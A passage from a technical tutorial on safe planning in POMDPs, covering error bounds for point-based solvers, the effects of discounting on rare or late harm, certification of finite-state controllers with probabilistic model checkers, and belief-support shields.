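4. Every entry is a sum of discounted rewards, so it lies between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). One round of backups therefore adds an error of at most (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ).
5. Each new round multiplies the earlier error by γ and adds a fresh one. The total is at most the error of one round times 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

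The true loss in the example is 12.2. The beliefs are 0.038 apart and the vectors differ by at most 1,002, so step 3 bounds the loss at 38. Step 4 doesn't use the actual vectors and, with γ = 0.95, gives a bound of 768.

The full bound is looser still. The rewards at the door span 1,010, so with γ = 0.95, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a δ of about 2.5 millionths. This takes some 400,000 evenly spaced beliefs with two states and more than 100 billion with three. A larger penalty widens the range of rewards and so requires even more beliefs. With a collision penalty of 10 million, the two-state problem would need about 4 billion.

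Solvers need far fewer beliefs. Without discounting, three well-chosen beliefs brought the value at the door to within 0.04 of the optimum. The theorem shows that denser sampling eventually works, and it justifies PBVI's practice of adding beliefs far from its existing ones. Its bound is too loose to be much use in judging a particular policy.

The theorem also takes for granted that the agent computes its belief accurately.

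### Close beliefs can differ in safety

Distance is a sensible measure for expected reward because a plan's value changes little between close beliefs. A hard constraint depends instead on the belief support, the set of states with probability above zero. A belief that the door is certainly clear and one that gives a blocked door a probability of one in ten million are only 0.0000002 apart, well within the spacing calculated above. Going satisfies the hard constraint at the first belief but violates it at the second. A solver that had sampled only the first belief would apply the same vector to both.

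A grid can preserve this difference. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) approximates the probability of reaching a target in models where every step gives the agent some chance of learning the true state. Its algorithm replaces each belief with the nearest grid point that has the same support, because the proof that values change gradually covers only beliefs with the same support. For an error of ε over T steps, the grid needs a fineness of k = (T + 1)|S|/ε, rounded up, where |S| is the number of states. With two states, 20 steps and an error of 0.05, k is 840.

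Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, go further for the same class of models. They first track only the supports of beliefs to find sets of supports in which the agent can remain forever, then approximate the long-run average reward within each set. PBVI's measure of distance does not separate a belief's support from its probabilities, and neither do the gaps between bounds that guide HSVI and SARSOP.

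### From value error to regret

An agent that acts on slightly wrong values can lose more than the error in those values, because it may repeat its mistake at every step. In their follow-up paper, Smith and Simmons prove that a policy using one-step lookahead has a regret of at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest value error. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 38. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 at the door would therefore take about 15 million evenly spaced beliefs. The factor drops to γ if a further exact backup would improve the stored values everywhere. Smith and Simmons say a small change to the update can ensure this property.

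Even spacing also wastes effort on beliefs that lie far in the future, where discounting makes errors less costly at the start. Smith and Simmons capture this with the discounted reachability of a belief,

ρ(b) = γ^L

where L is the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from b₀ to b. They then let the spacing between samples grow as ρ falls:

δ_p = max over reachable b of [ distance from b to the nearest sample / ρ(b)^p ]

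The designer chooses p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 0 gives the even spacing of Pineau and colleagues. For larger p, the earlier bounds still hold at b₀ if γ^(1−p) replaces γ and δ_p replaces δ.

The wider spacing at distant beliefs requires denser samples near the start, because γ^(1−p) is closer to one than γ. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, samples near the start must be about eight times closer together to keep the same guarantee on regret. The spacing can then be 1.6 times as wide as before at beliefs 100 steps away, and 21 times as wide at 200 steps.

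Discounted reachability does not account for how likely the agent is to reach a belief. A belief one step away has ρ = γ whether the probability of reaching it is 0.9 or one in a billion. Smith and Simmons started with discounted occupancy, which gives less weight to beliefs reached only through improbable transitions. That measure described the behaviour of existing solvers better, but their convergence proof did not work with it. Because the theorem uses discounted reachability instead, it requires samples even near the rare beliefs that solvers tend to neglect.

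### When HSVI stops

HSVI can give a guarantee without covering the belief space evenly, because it keeps searching until the gap between its upper and lower bounds at b₀ is at most ε. It ends each search path at the first belief, t steps away, where

gap(b) ≤ ε · γ^(−t)

The tolerance grows with depth because, after a backup, the gap at a belief is at most γ times the probability-weighted average of the gaps at the beliefs that may follow it. If every belief t steps from b₀ has a gap of ε · γ^(−t), backing up through those t steps therefore leaves a gap of at most ε at b₀.

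The tolerance becomes very large far from the start. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, HSVI allows a gap of 1.4 after 20 steps and 84 after 100. From step 149, the allowed gap exceeds 1,000, the full penalty for a collision at the door. Beyond a certain depth, which is at most 207 steps for the door's range of rewards, every belief meets the rule from the outset.

The resulting limit of ε on regret holds only from b₀. If the agent follows the policy from another belief, its regret is limited only by the gap at that belief, as Smith and Simmons state in a footnote to the algorithm. This restriction matters for safety because an agent that has just received an alarming observation is no longer at b₀.

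SARSOP relaxes the rule further. Kurniawati and colleagues point out that the tolerance need only hold somewhere along each path, so SARSOP can often end a path earlier. The solver stops when it reaches the target gap or runs out of time. If time runs out first, the error is bounded only by the gap that remains.

Kurniawati and colleagues also cite a theorem that explains why solvers can ignore so many beliefs. Suppose someone supplies a set of small balls covering every belief that an optimal policy visits. If each has a radius of

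(1 − γ)² · ε / (2γ · R_max)

where R_max is here the largest reward or penalty in absolute size, then a solver can find the optimal value at b₀ to within ε in time polynomial in the number of balls. For ε = 1 at the door, with γ = 0.95, the radius is about 1.3 millionths. The theorem does not require any coverage of beliefs that the optimal policy avoids. An agent whose policy is only nearly optimal may still reach them.

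The guarantee also depends on the upper bound, which is often harder to tighten than the lower bound. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops et al., 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. The agent is in one of two equally likely states and earns 1 for guessing correctly. It can also wait, which switches the state with probability 0.2 but reveals nothing. The true value is 0.5. The usual starting bound in SARSOP assumes that the agent learns each state one step late, so it gives waiting a value of 0.8γ, or 0.76 with γ = 0.95. Assuming a delay of two steps reduces this to 0.61. A solver may therefore have an optimal policy for some time before it can prove that the policy is good.

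### An alarm the solver never planned for

A policy can satisfy the guarantee and still ignore a warning. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step a machine runs. With probability 0.001, the machine has a hidden fault, in which case an alarm sounds at step 20. If the agent then stops the machine, the run ends without harm. If the agent keeps it running, the machine is destroyed, the agent receives a reward of −1,000, and the run ends. A machine without the fault can run forever. The discount factor is 0.95.

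The best policy runs the machine and stops it if the alarm sounds. A policy that ignores the alarm loses, in expected value at the start,

0.95^20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.36

Now give this problem to SARSOP with a target of ε = 0.5.

1. The lower bound can start from a policy that always takes the same action. Always running the machine is worth 20 without the fault and −345.7 with it, which averages to 19.63 at b₀.
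2. The upper bound can start from the value for an agent that sees the state. This agent would stop a faulty machine at step 20, so the bound is 19.99.
3. The gap is 0.36, which is already below 0.5. The solver stops before it has sampled any belief beyond b₀.

The solver returns a single vector labeled "run". Its guarantee is correct, since the regret at b₀ is 0.36, less than 2% of the optimal value. But when the alarm sounds, the agent knows the machine is faulty and still keeps it running, for a loss of 1,000 at that belief.

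A stricter target of ε = 0.3 solves the problem because the initial gap is then too wide, so the algorithm has to explore. Under HSVI's rules, the gap stays above the tolerance at every step up to step 19. The algorithm then compares the two possible observations by multiplying each one's probability by the amount its gap exceeds the tolerance. The result is 0.001 × (1,000 − 0.84), or about 1, for the alarm and negative for silence, where the two bounds already agree. The algorithm therefore follows the alarm, performs a backup and finds that stopping is better.

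But no single ε works for all such hazards. If the fault had a probability of one in a million, a policy that ignored the alarm would lose only 0.00036 at the start, so the guarantee would rule out that policy only if ε were smaller than 0.00036. A designer who doesn't know which rare events matter cannot tell in advance how small ε should be.

The agent could also avoid this failure with one-step lookahead. At the alarm, it would compare stopping, worth 0, with running on, worth −1,000, and would stop. One-step lookahead helps less when preventing the harm takes two actions. Suppose the agent must release a lock before it can stop the machine, and still has time to do both. If the only stored plan is to keep running, releasing the lock appears to achieve nothing, so the agent has no reason to do it.

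### What discounting does to late harm

In the machine example, discounting reduced the expected loss from 1 to 0.36. It can also change which policy is optimal, even if the harm is certain and the solver is perfect. With γ = 0.95, a certain loss of 1,000 that lies 100 steps ahead has a discounted value of only 5.9, so an agent would accept it in exchange for an immediate reward of 6.

A discount factor closer to one would help, but it makes the problem harder to solve. The table uses the door's reward range of 1,010. Its last two columns give the number of evenly spaced beliefs that the PBVI bound requires for an error of 1 with two states, and the maximum depth HSVI could need to search when ε = 0.5.

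| Discount factor | Present weight of a loss of 1,000 in 100 steps | Beliefs required by the PBVI bound | Maximum search depth in HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.9 | 404,000 | 207 |
| 0.99 | 366 | 10.1 million | 1,216 |
| 0.999 | 905 | 1.01 billion | 14,512 |

These are worst-case figures, but Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) describe the same trade-off in practice in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. They write that methods based on discounted reward can satisfy requirements such as never entering a bad state "with high reliability". But enforcing probabilities close to 0 or 1 requires a discount factor close to 1, which drastically reduces the size of problem these methods can handle. They conclude that both point-based solvers and planners that search by random simulation are "not suitable to deliver provably safe policies".

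Discounting also distorts a solver's estimate of risk. A common way to compute the probability of reaching a set of states is to give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals that probability. In *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) prove that for any discount factor γ below 1, the optimal value is strictly lower than the highest achievable probability whenever reaching the target takes more than one step. If the optimal policy needs n steps to reach the target with probability p, the discounted value can be as low as γ^n · p.

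Suppose an engineer uses this method to find the highest probability of entering a forbidden state under any policy. If the true probability is 0.5 and entry occurs at step 100, the discounted value with γ = 0.95 is 0.003. HSVI might report an upper bound of 0.004, which is valid for the discounted value but far below the actual risk of 0.5.

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that discounted reward can approximate a policy's probability of staying safe as closely as desired. The reward is −1 for entering a bad state and 0 otherwise. As the discount factor approaches one, the policy's expected discounted reward plus one approaches its probability of staying safe, but some error remains for any fixed factor below one. Their experiments used a planner with a factor of 0.95 and relied on a separate check of the finished policy.

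Setting the discount factor to exactly one removes the distortion, but HSVI's search is then no longer certain to end, because the tolerance ε · γ^(−t) stops growing with depth. Ho and colleagues give an example in which the action with the highest upper bound leads back to the same belief. The gap between the bounds there never changes, so the algorithm can follow this loop forever. Their undiscounted solver, HSVI-RP, includes changes to deal with such loops.

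Undiscounted solving can still work well. In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) ran SARSOP with a discount factor of one, so that its values were probabilities of completing a task correctly. In a rock-sampling problem with 12,545 states, a rover had to collect a good rock and reach the exit without ever picking up a bad one. After 87 seconds, the solver had bounded the maximum probability of success between 0.979 and 0.980.

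A smaller problem, with 2,402 states, was harder to solve. A drone had to reach a corner of a grid without being detected by a ground agent, which the drone could see only from nearby. SARSOP ran for about three and a half hours and reached its memory limit with a gap of 0.019, nearly twice the target of 0.01. Bouton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many possible positions of the unseen agent. The lower bound on the probability of success was 0.94, which does not rule out a failure rate of 6%.

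As *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) explains, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, even to within one third. Discounting replaces this problem with one that a solver can approximate to any accuracy.

### Deriving a risk limit from a value bound

A value bound can sometimes provide a limit on risk. Suppose harm ends the run and costs P, and there is no discounting. Let G be an upper limit on what the agent could earn if harm cost nothing, and L the expected reward that the solver guarantees from b₀. The policy earns at most G before the penalty and at least L after it, so

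probability of harm ≤ (G − L) / P

At the door, G is 6, the average reward of a robot that sees the state. With the optimal value of 2.73 and a penalty of 1,000, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 306 on the collision risk. The actual risk is 1 in 1,640.

With discounting, the formula bounds only the discounted risk. For the machine, G is 19.99 and L is 19.63, so the formula gives 0.00036, although the policy causes harm with probability 0.001. Dividing by γ^n gives a valid bound on the undiscounted probability if the harm cannot occur after step n. For n = 20, this bound is 0.001. If the harm could occur at any time, the correction factor 1/γ^n would have no upper limit.

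### Separating the three causes

Three variants of the machine show the separate effects of the objective, the sampling and the discount. Each variant sets the penalty for harm at 1,000 and omits the machine's earnings. The solver starts with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.5. If a variant includes a repair, the agent can make it only at the start, and nothing else prevents the harm.

| Cause | Situation | Policy | Effect of a smaller ε | Effect of a discount factor nearer one |
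|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fault with probability 0.0001; an alarm at step 20 allows the agent to stop in time | May ignore the alarm | Below 0.036, the agent must respond | None: the loss is at most 0.1 |
| Discount | Certain harm at step 100; a repair costs 10 | Skips the repair | None | At 0.96, the repair becomes worthwhile |
| Objective | Harm with probability 0.001 and no alarm; a repair costs 10 | Skips the repair | None | None: the expected loss is at most 1 |

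In the sampling case, the optimal policy is safe, but the solver has failed to find it. More computation can help if the designer requires enough precision. In the discount case, the solver may have found the exact optimum, but the discount factor gives too little weight to the future.

In the objective case, skipping the repair maximises expected reward even without discounting, because the repair costs ten times the expected loss. The designer would have to raise the penalty above 10,000 or add a constraint.

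## Certifying a finished policy before it runs

A certificate is a proven upper bound on the probability that a policy will ever enter a forbidden state. An engineer can compare this bound with the limit Δ of a chance constraint before the agent starts. If the bound is zero, the policy meets the hard constraint. The proof applies to the POMDP, so the bound may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

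### What the solver's own value proves

The bound of 1 in 306 on the door's collision risk relied on knowing what a robot that sees the state would earn. A cruder certificate needs only the best possible total for a run with a collision, −1,000, and for a run without one, 10. If p is the probability of a collision, the policy's value is at most 10(1 − p) − 1,000p. For the optimal value of 2.73, this gives

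p ≤ (10 − 2.73) / 1,010 = 0.72%

The true figure is 0.061%, about a twelfth of the formula's upper bound, because the formula attributes the whole shortfall of 7.27 from the best possible total to collisions. Collisions account for only 0.62 of it, while detours account for 4.44 and looks for 2.22. For a policy that isn't optimal, any proven lower bound on its value can replace 2.73 in the formula. With discounting, the formula limits only the discounted probability of failure.

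If the reward is 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, the value of a fixed policy is exactly its collision probability. The solver computed the stored alpha-vectors for a different reward, so they do not give this probability, and the engineer has to evaluate the policy again with the new reward.

### From a controller to a Markov chain

This evaluation is simplest for a finite-state controller, a policy with finite memory. Each node n of the controller has an action a_n, and a rule δ(n, o) gives the next node after observation o. The controller does not track a belief. The controller for the robot that waits for a lead of three needs three "look" nodes, for leads of zero, one and two, plus one node for going and one for detouring.

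Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain. The pair (s, n) of hidden state and current node forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now:

Pr(s′, n′ | s, n) = Σ_o T(s, a_n, s′) · O(s′, a_n, o), summed over the observations o for which δ(n, o) = n′

Let x(s, n) be the probability of ever entering a forbidden state from this pair. It is 1 if s is forbidden and 0 if no path leads from the pair to a forbidden state. Everywhere else,

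x(s, n) = Σ_s′,n′ Pr(s′, n′ | s, n) · x(s′, n′)

This is a system of linear equations, one for each pair. At a blocked door, with x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the three "look" nodes, the equations are

x₀ = 0.1 · x₁

x₁ = 0.1 · x₂ + 0.9 · x₀

x₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 · x₁

The solution is x₀ = 1/820. Half of all doors are blocked, so the robot collides once in 1,640 runs, as before.

Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM build and solve these systems automatically. Chakraborty and colleagues note that this takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. The chain includes every observation with a probability above zero, so the calculation accounts for even rare alarms. For the machine with the hidden fault, a controller that always runs the machine has a computed failure probability of 0.001, even though its regret is within the solver's tolerance.

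A hard constraint is even easier to check. The failure probability is zero exactly when no path in the chain leads from the start to a forbidden state, and a graph search can determine this without solving any equations.

### What a set of alpha-vectors becomes

A controller can be built from a point-based solver's backups, although the solver does not output one itself. Whenever the solver builds a vector, it picks one continuation vector for each observation. If it records these choices, each vector can serve as a node, and the choices define the rule δ. The agent starts at the best vector for b₀ and, after each observation, moves to the continuation vector recorded for it.

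This controller can behave differently from an agent that looks up the best vector again at every belief. After three backups in the door example, the best vector at the even belief was (5.12, −0.11). Its plan is to go after three clear readings in a row and to detour at the first blocked one. A robot that followed the links carried out this plan exactly. Its average reward was 2.51, and it collided once in 2,000 runs.

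Suppose the robot has the same five vectors but looks up the best one after each reading. After one clear and one blocked reading, it is back at the even belief, where the best vector has the label "look", so it looks again instead of detouring. It takes the same action as the optimal robot at every belief it can reach, so it earns 2.73 and collides once in 1,640 runs. Looking up the vector raises the average reward, but here it also raises the risk. A certificate for the linked controller does not apply to the lookup policy, so the agent has to run the version that the engineer checked.

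To certify the lookup policy, the engineer can turn each belief it reaches into a node. This works at the door, where there are only three beliefs at which the robot looks. If the robot also had a second sensor that was right 80% of the time, each reading would multiply or divide the odds by nine or four, depending on the sensor, and infinitely many beliefs could lie between the thresholds for going and detouring. The engineer could still follow the chain for a limited number of steps and count every unfinished run as a collision, which gives a valid but looser certificate.

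Even a simple behaviour can need a large controller. In one test problem from Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot must move right 50 times and then down, but it cannot tell the cells of the hallway apart. The controller therefore has to count the moves, and the one they computed has 53 nodes.

### Why checking is possible when searching is not

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP with an unlimited horizon, whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. This holds even if the agent observes nothing. Its policy is then a sequence of actions, and the POMDP acts as a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts it with some probability. Whether some string is accepted with a probability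 above a given threshold is known to be undecidable.

A fixed controller avoids this problem because its memory is finite, so the chain is finite too. A search for the best policy has no such limit, since more memory might always help. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless prove that if any policy stays safe forever with a probability above a threshold α, some finite controller does too. The proof has four steps.

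1. Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy can stay safe forever with probability one.
2. With probability one, a run that stays safe forever reaches W at some point.
3. A policy that stays safe with a probability above α must therefore reach W within some finite number of steps, d, with a probability that is also above α.
4. A controller can memorise the whole history for d steps and, once it reaches W, switch to a finite-memory policy that stays safe from there.

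A program could therefore list all controllers in order of size and check each one. It eventually finds a good enough controller if one exists but otherwise never stops, and no general test can determine in advance which will happen. The controller from the proof can also be very large. With two observations and d = 20, it may have to distinguish more than a million histories.

Restricting the problem makes it decidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows this for policies with a small memory that should reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to one. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study models in which the agent is certain to learn the exact state again and again. In these models, tracking only belief supports gives exact answers for several kinds of requirement that must hold with probability one.

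Fixing the number of steps also makes the problem decidable, but it is still PSPACE-complete, so in practice the computing time can grow exponentially. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Finite-Horizon POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2019) adapts point-based solving to this case because the existing solvers with quality guarantees assumed an infinite horizon.

### Solving for the probability itself

A solver can maximise the probability of success from the outset, instead of leaving the policy to be certified afterwards. The solver's lower bound on that probability then certifies the policy. If the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.98, it causes harm with probability at most 0.02. Bouton and colleagues obtained such bounds from SARSOP with a discount factor of one. Their three-step method lets the designer state the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually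 reach the exit and never pick up a bad rock".

1. Translate the requirement into an automaton that records how much of the task the agent has completed, and combine its states with those of the POMDP.
2. Find the combined states from which the agent, if it could see the state, could be certain to satisfy the requirement.
3. Give a reward of 1 for reaching one of these states and 0 otherwise, and run the solver.

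A certificate's usefulness depends on the requirement it checks. The rover can satisfy "never pick up a bad rock" with probability one by ignoring all the rocks, so a useful certificate for it has to combine the safety requirement with the task. On a grid where moves sometimes go in an unintended direction, the maximum probability of satisfying "never enter cell C" is zero, because every policy eventually enters C. Bouton and colleagues also simulated one grid policy 10,000 times and found a success rate of about 0.90, close to the solver's lower bound.

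HSVI-RP, the undiscounted solver of Ho and colleagues, produces the same kind of bounds but handles loops. Suppose two beliefs lead to each other, both have an upper bound of 1, and the only way out of the loop succeeds with probability 0.8. A backup at either belief copies the 1 from the other, so neither bound ever falls. HSVI-RP periodically resets the upper bound of every explored belief to its lower bound, keeps the upper bounds only at the unexplored edge of the search, and recalculates until the values settle. The values then rise from below, and because the exit is the loop's only source of value, both upper bounds settle at 0.8.

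The solver also merges repeated beliefs, favours actions and observations it has rarely explored, and limits the length of each search path. In the experiments, the limit started at 200 steps and rose by 10 whenever the bounds stopped improving. Ho and colleagues prove that both bounds are valid at every stage. The lower bound converges to the optimum if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but in some problems the upper bound never converges.

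They compared HSVI-RP with existing tools on 11 problems, with a two-hour limit. PAYNT searches for controllers of increasing size, and SAYNT combines it with Storm's exploration of beliefs. The table shows results for four of the problems, as probabilities of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle or, in the refuelling problems, running out of energy. PAYNT and SAYNT give only lower bounds on these probabilities.

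| Problem | States | PAYNT | SAYNT | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with five obstacles | 401 | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.782 to 0.783 |
| Refuelling, 8 × 8 grid | 470 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 to 0.446 |
| Refuelling, 20 × 20 grid | 6,834 | 0.018 | 0.204 | 0.328 to 0.999 |
| Drone, 4 × 4 grid | 1,226 | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.884 to 0.957 |

On eight of the 11 problems, the two bounds of HSVI-RP came within 0.001 of each other. The upper bound limits what any policy can achieve, though it doesn't certify the computed one. In the first row, no policy can succeed with a probability noticeably above 0.782, so an engineer who needs 0.9 has to change the robot or its task. In the third row, the bounds show only that the computed policy succeeds with a probability of at least 0.328.

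Ho and colleagues also tried SARSOP with six discount factors. A factor of 0.99999 gave nearly correct bounds on the 401-state grid in under a second. On a refuelling problem with only 208 states, the bounds for the same factor were still 0.20 and 0.98 after 15 minutes. A designer therefore cannot rely on a single factor close to one.

### Building the constraint into the backup

The solvers above ignore ordinary reward. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2019), in *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Boolean and Quantitative Objectives*, keep reward and treat safety as a condition that a plan either meets or fails. A plan is valid if, whatever the agent observes, it reaches a belief within a fixed number of steps where the probability of being in a goal state is above 1 − δ₁, and the probability of being in an unsafe state stays below δ₂ at every belief along the way.

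The algorithm first finds any valid policy. It writes the requirement as a logical formula, uses a constraint solver to find one valid sequence of actions and observations, and then fills in the branches for the other observations. It then improves the reward with modified point-based backups. After each observation, a backup considers only continuations that are valid from the resulting belief. If no stored plan is valid there, the constraint solver looks for a new one, and if it finds none, the algorithm rejects the action.

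Every policy that the algorithm produces is therefore valid, however few beliefs it has sampled. Sparse sampling can cost reward but not validity, whereas in an ordinary point-based solver it can cost both. The loss of reward from b₀ is at most

h · (r_max − r_min) · d + δ_π

where h is the maximum number of steps, r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and d is the largest distance from any belief on a valid plan to the nearest sampled one. The last term, δ_π, is the most reward that the policy gives up at any sampled belief compared with an unconstrained optimum, and it may never reach zero.

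Wang and colleagues tested the method on a robot that fetches a cup in a kitchen with 36 regions and up to three obstacles in uncertain places. With three obstacles, the model has more than 100,000 states. The full algorithm took about an hour and reached a reward of −16.9. A version that did not look for new valid plans took under five minutes but reached only −31.8.

In a second problem, a robot had to find and tag a moving target. SARSOP's policy earned a slightly higher reward than the valid policy (−6.02 compared with −6.87), but it never reached a belief in which the probability of a successful tag was above 0.539. The valid policy was certain to reach a belief in which that probability was at least 0.6.

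Wang and colleagues also ran a physical robot ten times in an office. In one run, it failed to detect a wet-floor sign and entered an unsafe state. They attribute this to the small risk that the threshold allows. Ten runs are too few to test this explanation, because with a true failure rate of 1%, about 10% of ten-run series would contain a failure.

The threshold δ₂ applies to each step separately. Wang, Newaz and colleagues (2021), in *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives*, point out that it does not limit the risk of a whole run to δ₂. If each of 20 steps carries a new and independent risk of 1%, the risk of the run is 18%. Adding the risks of the steps gives a valid limit of 20 · δ₂, so an engineer can certify 1% for the run by setting δ₂ to 0.05%. The paper's method also reduces computation by planning for only a sample of the possible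 observations. The robot has to plan again if it receives an observation that the plan does not cover, and the plan's failure rate is at most the probability of such an observation.

### Extracting a controller that a model checker can verify

Recent work, such as the program CPLUS by Chakraborty and colleagues, often searches for a policy with a method that has no guarantees and verifies only the finished policy.

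1. Ask a planner which action it would take after various histories, and generalise the answers into a small controller.
2. Use Storm to compute the controller's probability of staying safe, and stop if it exceeds the threshold.
3. Otherwise, obtain from Storm a set of failing paths whose total probability is too high for the threshold.
4. Find a point on these paths where the controller and the planner choose different actions, correct the controller there and return to step 2.

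In a small example, a robot on a 4 × 3 grid must stay safe with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot sees only the colour of its cell. The first controller always moves the robot right, and the robot leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.66. The corrected controller, which has four nodes, moves the robot right three times and then up and down between safe cells, which keeps it safe with probability 0.729.

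CPLUS may run forever or stop without returning a controller, particularly if the planner's own policy is unsafe or needs infinite memory. But any controller it returns has passed the check. Chakraborty and colleagues used the online planner DESPOT and, in some tests, a policy computed by Storm. They did not try a stored point-based policy, but the method should work with one, since it only needs a policy that gives an action after each history.

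On the 50-step hallway, CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. PAYNT did better on random grids with holes, where a single-node controller is often enough. On 20 × 20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded on four of five within hundredths of a second, and CPLUS succeeded on none. Storm explored millions of beliefs on these grids but could not certify a safety probability above zero, because it had no safe policy for the beliefs where its exploration stopped. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) also found no overall winner. In one set of tests, its new tool and PAYNT each solved 16 problems that the other could not.

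*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to neural policies. Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network in simulation, extract a finite-state controller that imitates it and evaluate the controller in Storm. The guarantee applies only to the controller, not to the network. If the true model could be any of a finite set, they use PAYNT to find the model in which the controller performs worst, then continue training on that model. They report that their method outperforms existing solvers on problems with large state spaces.

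### When a certificate is enough

A run-time layer that enforces a risk limit is unnecessary if the certified risk is below that limit, the agent runs exactly the certified controller, and the engineer trusts the model. Running the controller also takes little computation, since each observation requires only a table lookup. The limit must cover the whole period of use, because a risk that is acceptable at one door adds up over many doors.

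A certificate from b₀ may also be too weak if the limit applies after every history. The engineer can check this stricter limit with the same equations, since they give the risk for every state and node. The risk from a given history onward is the average of these risks, weighted by the belief after that history.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states multiplied by the number of nodes. In experiments by Bouton and colleagues, SARSOP used 301 belief points for the rock-sampling problem, which has 12,545 states. With one node per point, the chain would have at most 3.8 million state-node pairs. The drone problem has only 2,402 states, but SARSOP used 41,799 points, which would give up to about 100 million pairs. An engineer cannot build the chain if there are too many states to list.

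Engineers then usually simulate the policy instead. If n independent runs contain no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure, and engineers have to repeat them after every change to the policy.

If the certified risk is too high, the engineer can compute a new policy with a larger penalty or an explicit limit and repeat the check. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the policy and block its dangerous actions at run time.

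## Shields that block every action that could lead to harm

A shield is a safety layer that lets the agent choose only from a computed set of safe actions. The strictest shields enforce a hard constraint by blocking every action that has any chance of leading to a situation from which the agent cannot be certain of avoiding harm. A shield can be used with a stored point-based policy, an online planner or a learned policy, though the published experiments described here use planners, learned policies and random policies.

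### Why only the belief support matters

At the door, the belief support (the states with nonzero probability) is {clear, blocked} whether the probability that the door is blocked is 0.5 or 0.001.

Harm is possible if at least one finite path with nonzero probability leads from the current belief to a forbidden state. A path's probability is the belief's probability of the first state multiplied by the probabilities of the transitions and observations that follow. This product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so changing a factor from 0.5 to 0.001 makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out. Junges and colleagues therefore treat all beliefs with the same support alike. If some policy can meet the hard constraint from one of them, some policy can meet it from the others.

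An agent can track the support without knowing any probabilities. After action a and observation o, the old support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

The shield depends only on which transitions and observations are possible, not on how likely they are. This is convenient because an engineer may know that a wheel can slip without knowing how often.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) examine how accurate the model's transitions must be in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. If the shield only has to prevent harm, the model must include every transition that can occur, but it may also include some that can't, since these only make the shield more cautious. If the shield also has to ensure that the agent reaches a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because otherwise the shield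 might rely on a route that does not exist.

### Computing the winning region

The belief-support model has one state for each possible support. An action taken in support B can lead to any support B′ that a possible observation would produce. The agent always knows its current support, so the model is fully observed. It is also finite, with at most 2^|S| − 1 supports for |S| hidden states.

A winning region is a set of supports from which some policy can meet the hard constraint forever. The following procedure finds the largest one.

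1. Start with every support that contains no forbidden state.
2. Remove a support if each of its actions could lead to a support outside the current set.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

Suppose the door stands at the bottom of a slope. At the top, the robot can look, detour or start down, but once on the slope it can only roll through the doorway. The support "on the slope, door clear or blocked" contains no forbidden state, so the first step keeps it. The second step removes it because the only action available there may lead to a collision. The corresponding support at the top of the slope stays in the region because the robot can still detour.

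At run time, the shield checks each action a at the current support B.

1. For every observation that could follow a from some state in B, it computes the next support.
2. It allows a only if all of these supports are in the winning region.
3. Once the agent has taken an allowed action and received an observation, the matching support becomes the new B.

At the top of the slope, the shield blocks "start down" unless the door is clear in every state in the support. Checking for collisions only one step ahead would let the robot start down and discover a blocked door too late to avoid hitting it.

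If the model includes every possible transition and observation, the true state is always in the support. The support never leaves the winning region, and no support in that region contains a forbidden state, so the agent never reaches one. At least one allowed action also remains at every step, because the procedure removes any support without one.

A result proved in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows why the region matters for an agent that runs indefinitely. If no situation the agent can reach allows it to stay safe with certainty, every policy causes harm with at least some fixed positive probability q within some fixed number of steps. The chance of avoiding harm for k such periods is at most (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. With q = 0.01, it is below 0.7% after 500 periods.

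### Reaching a goal as well

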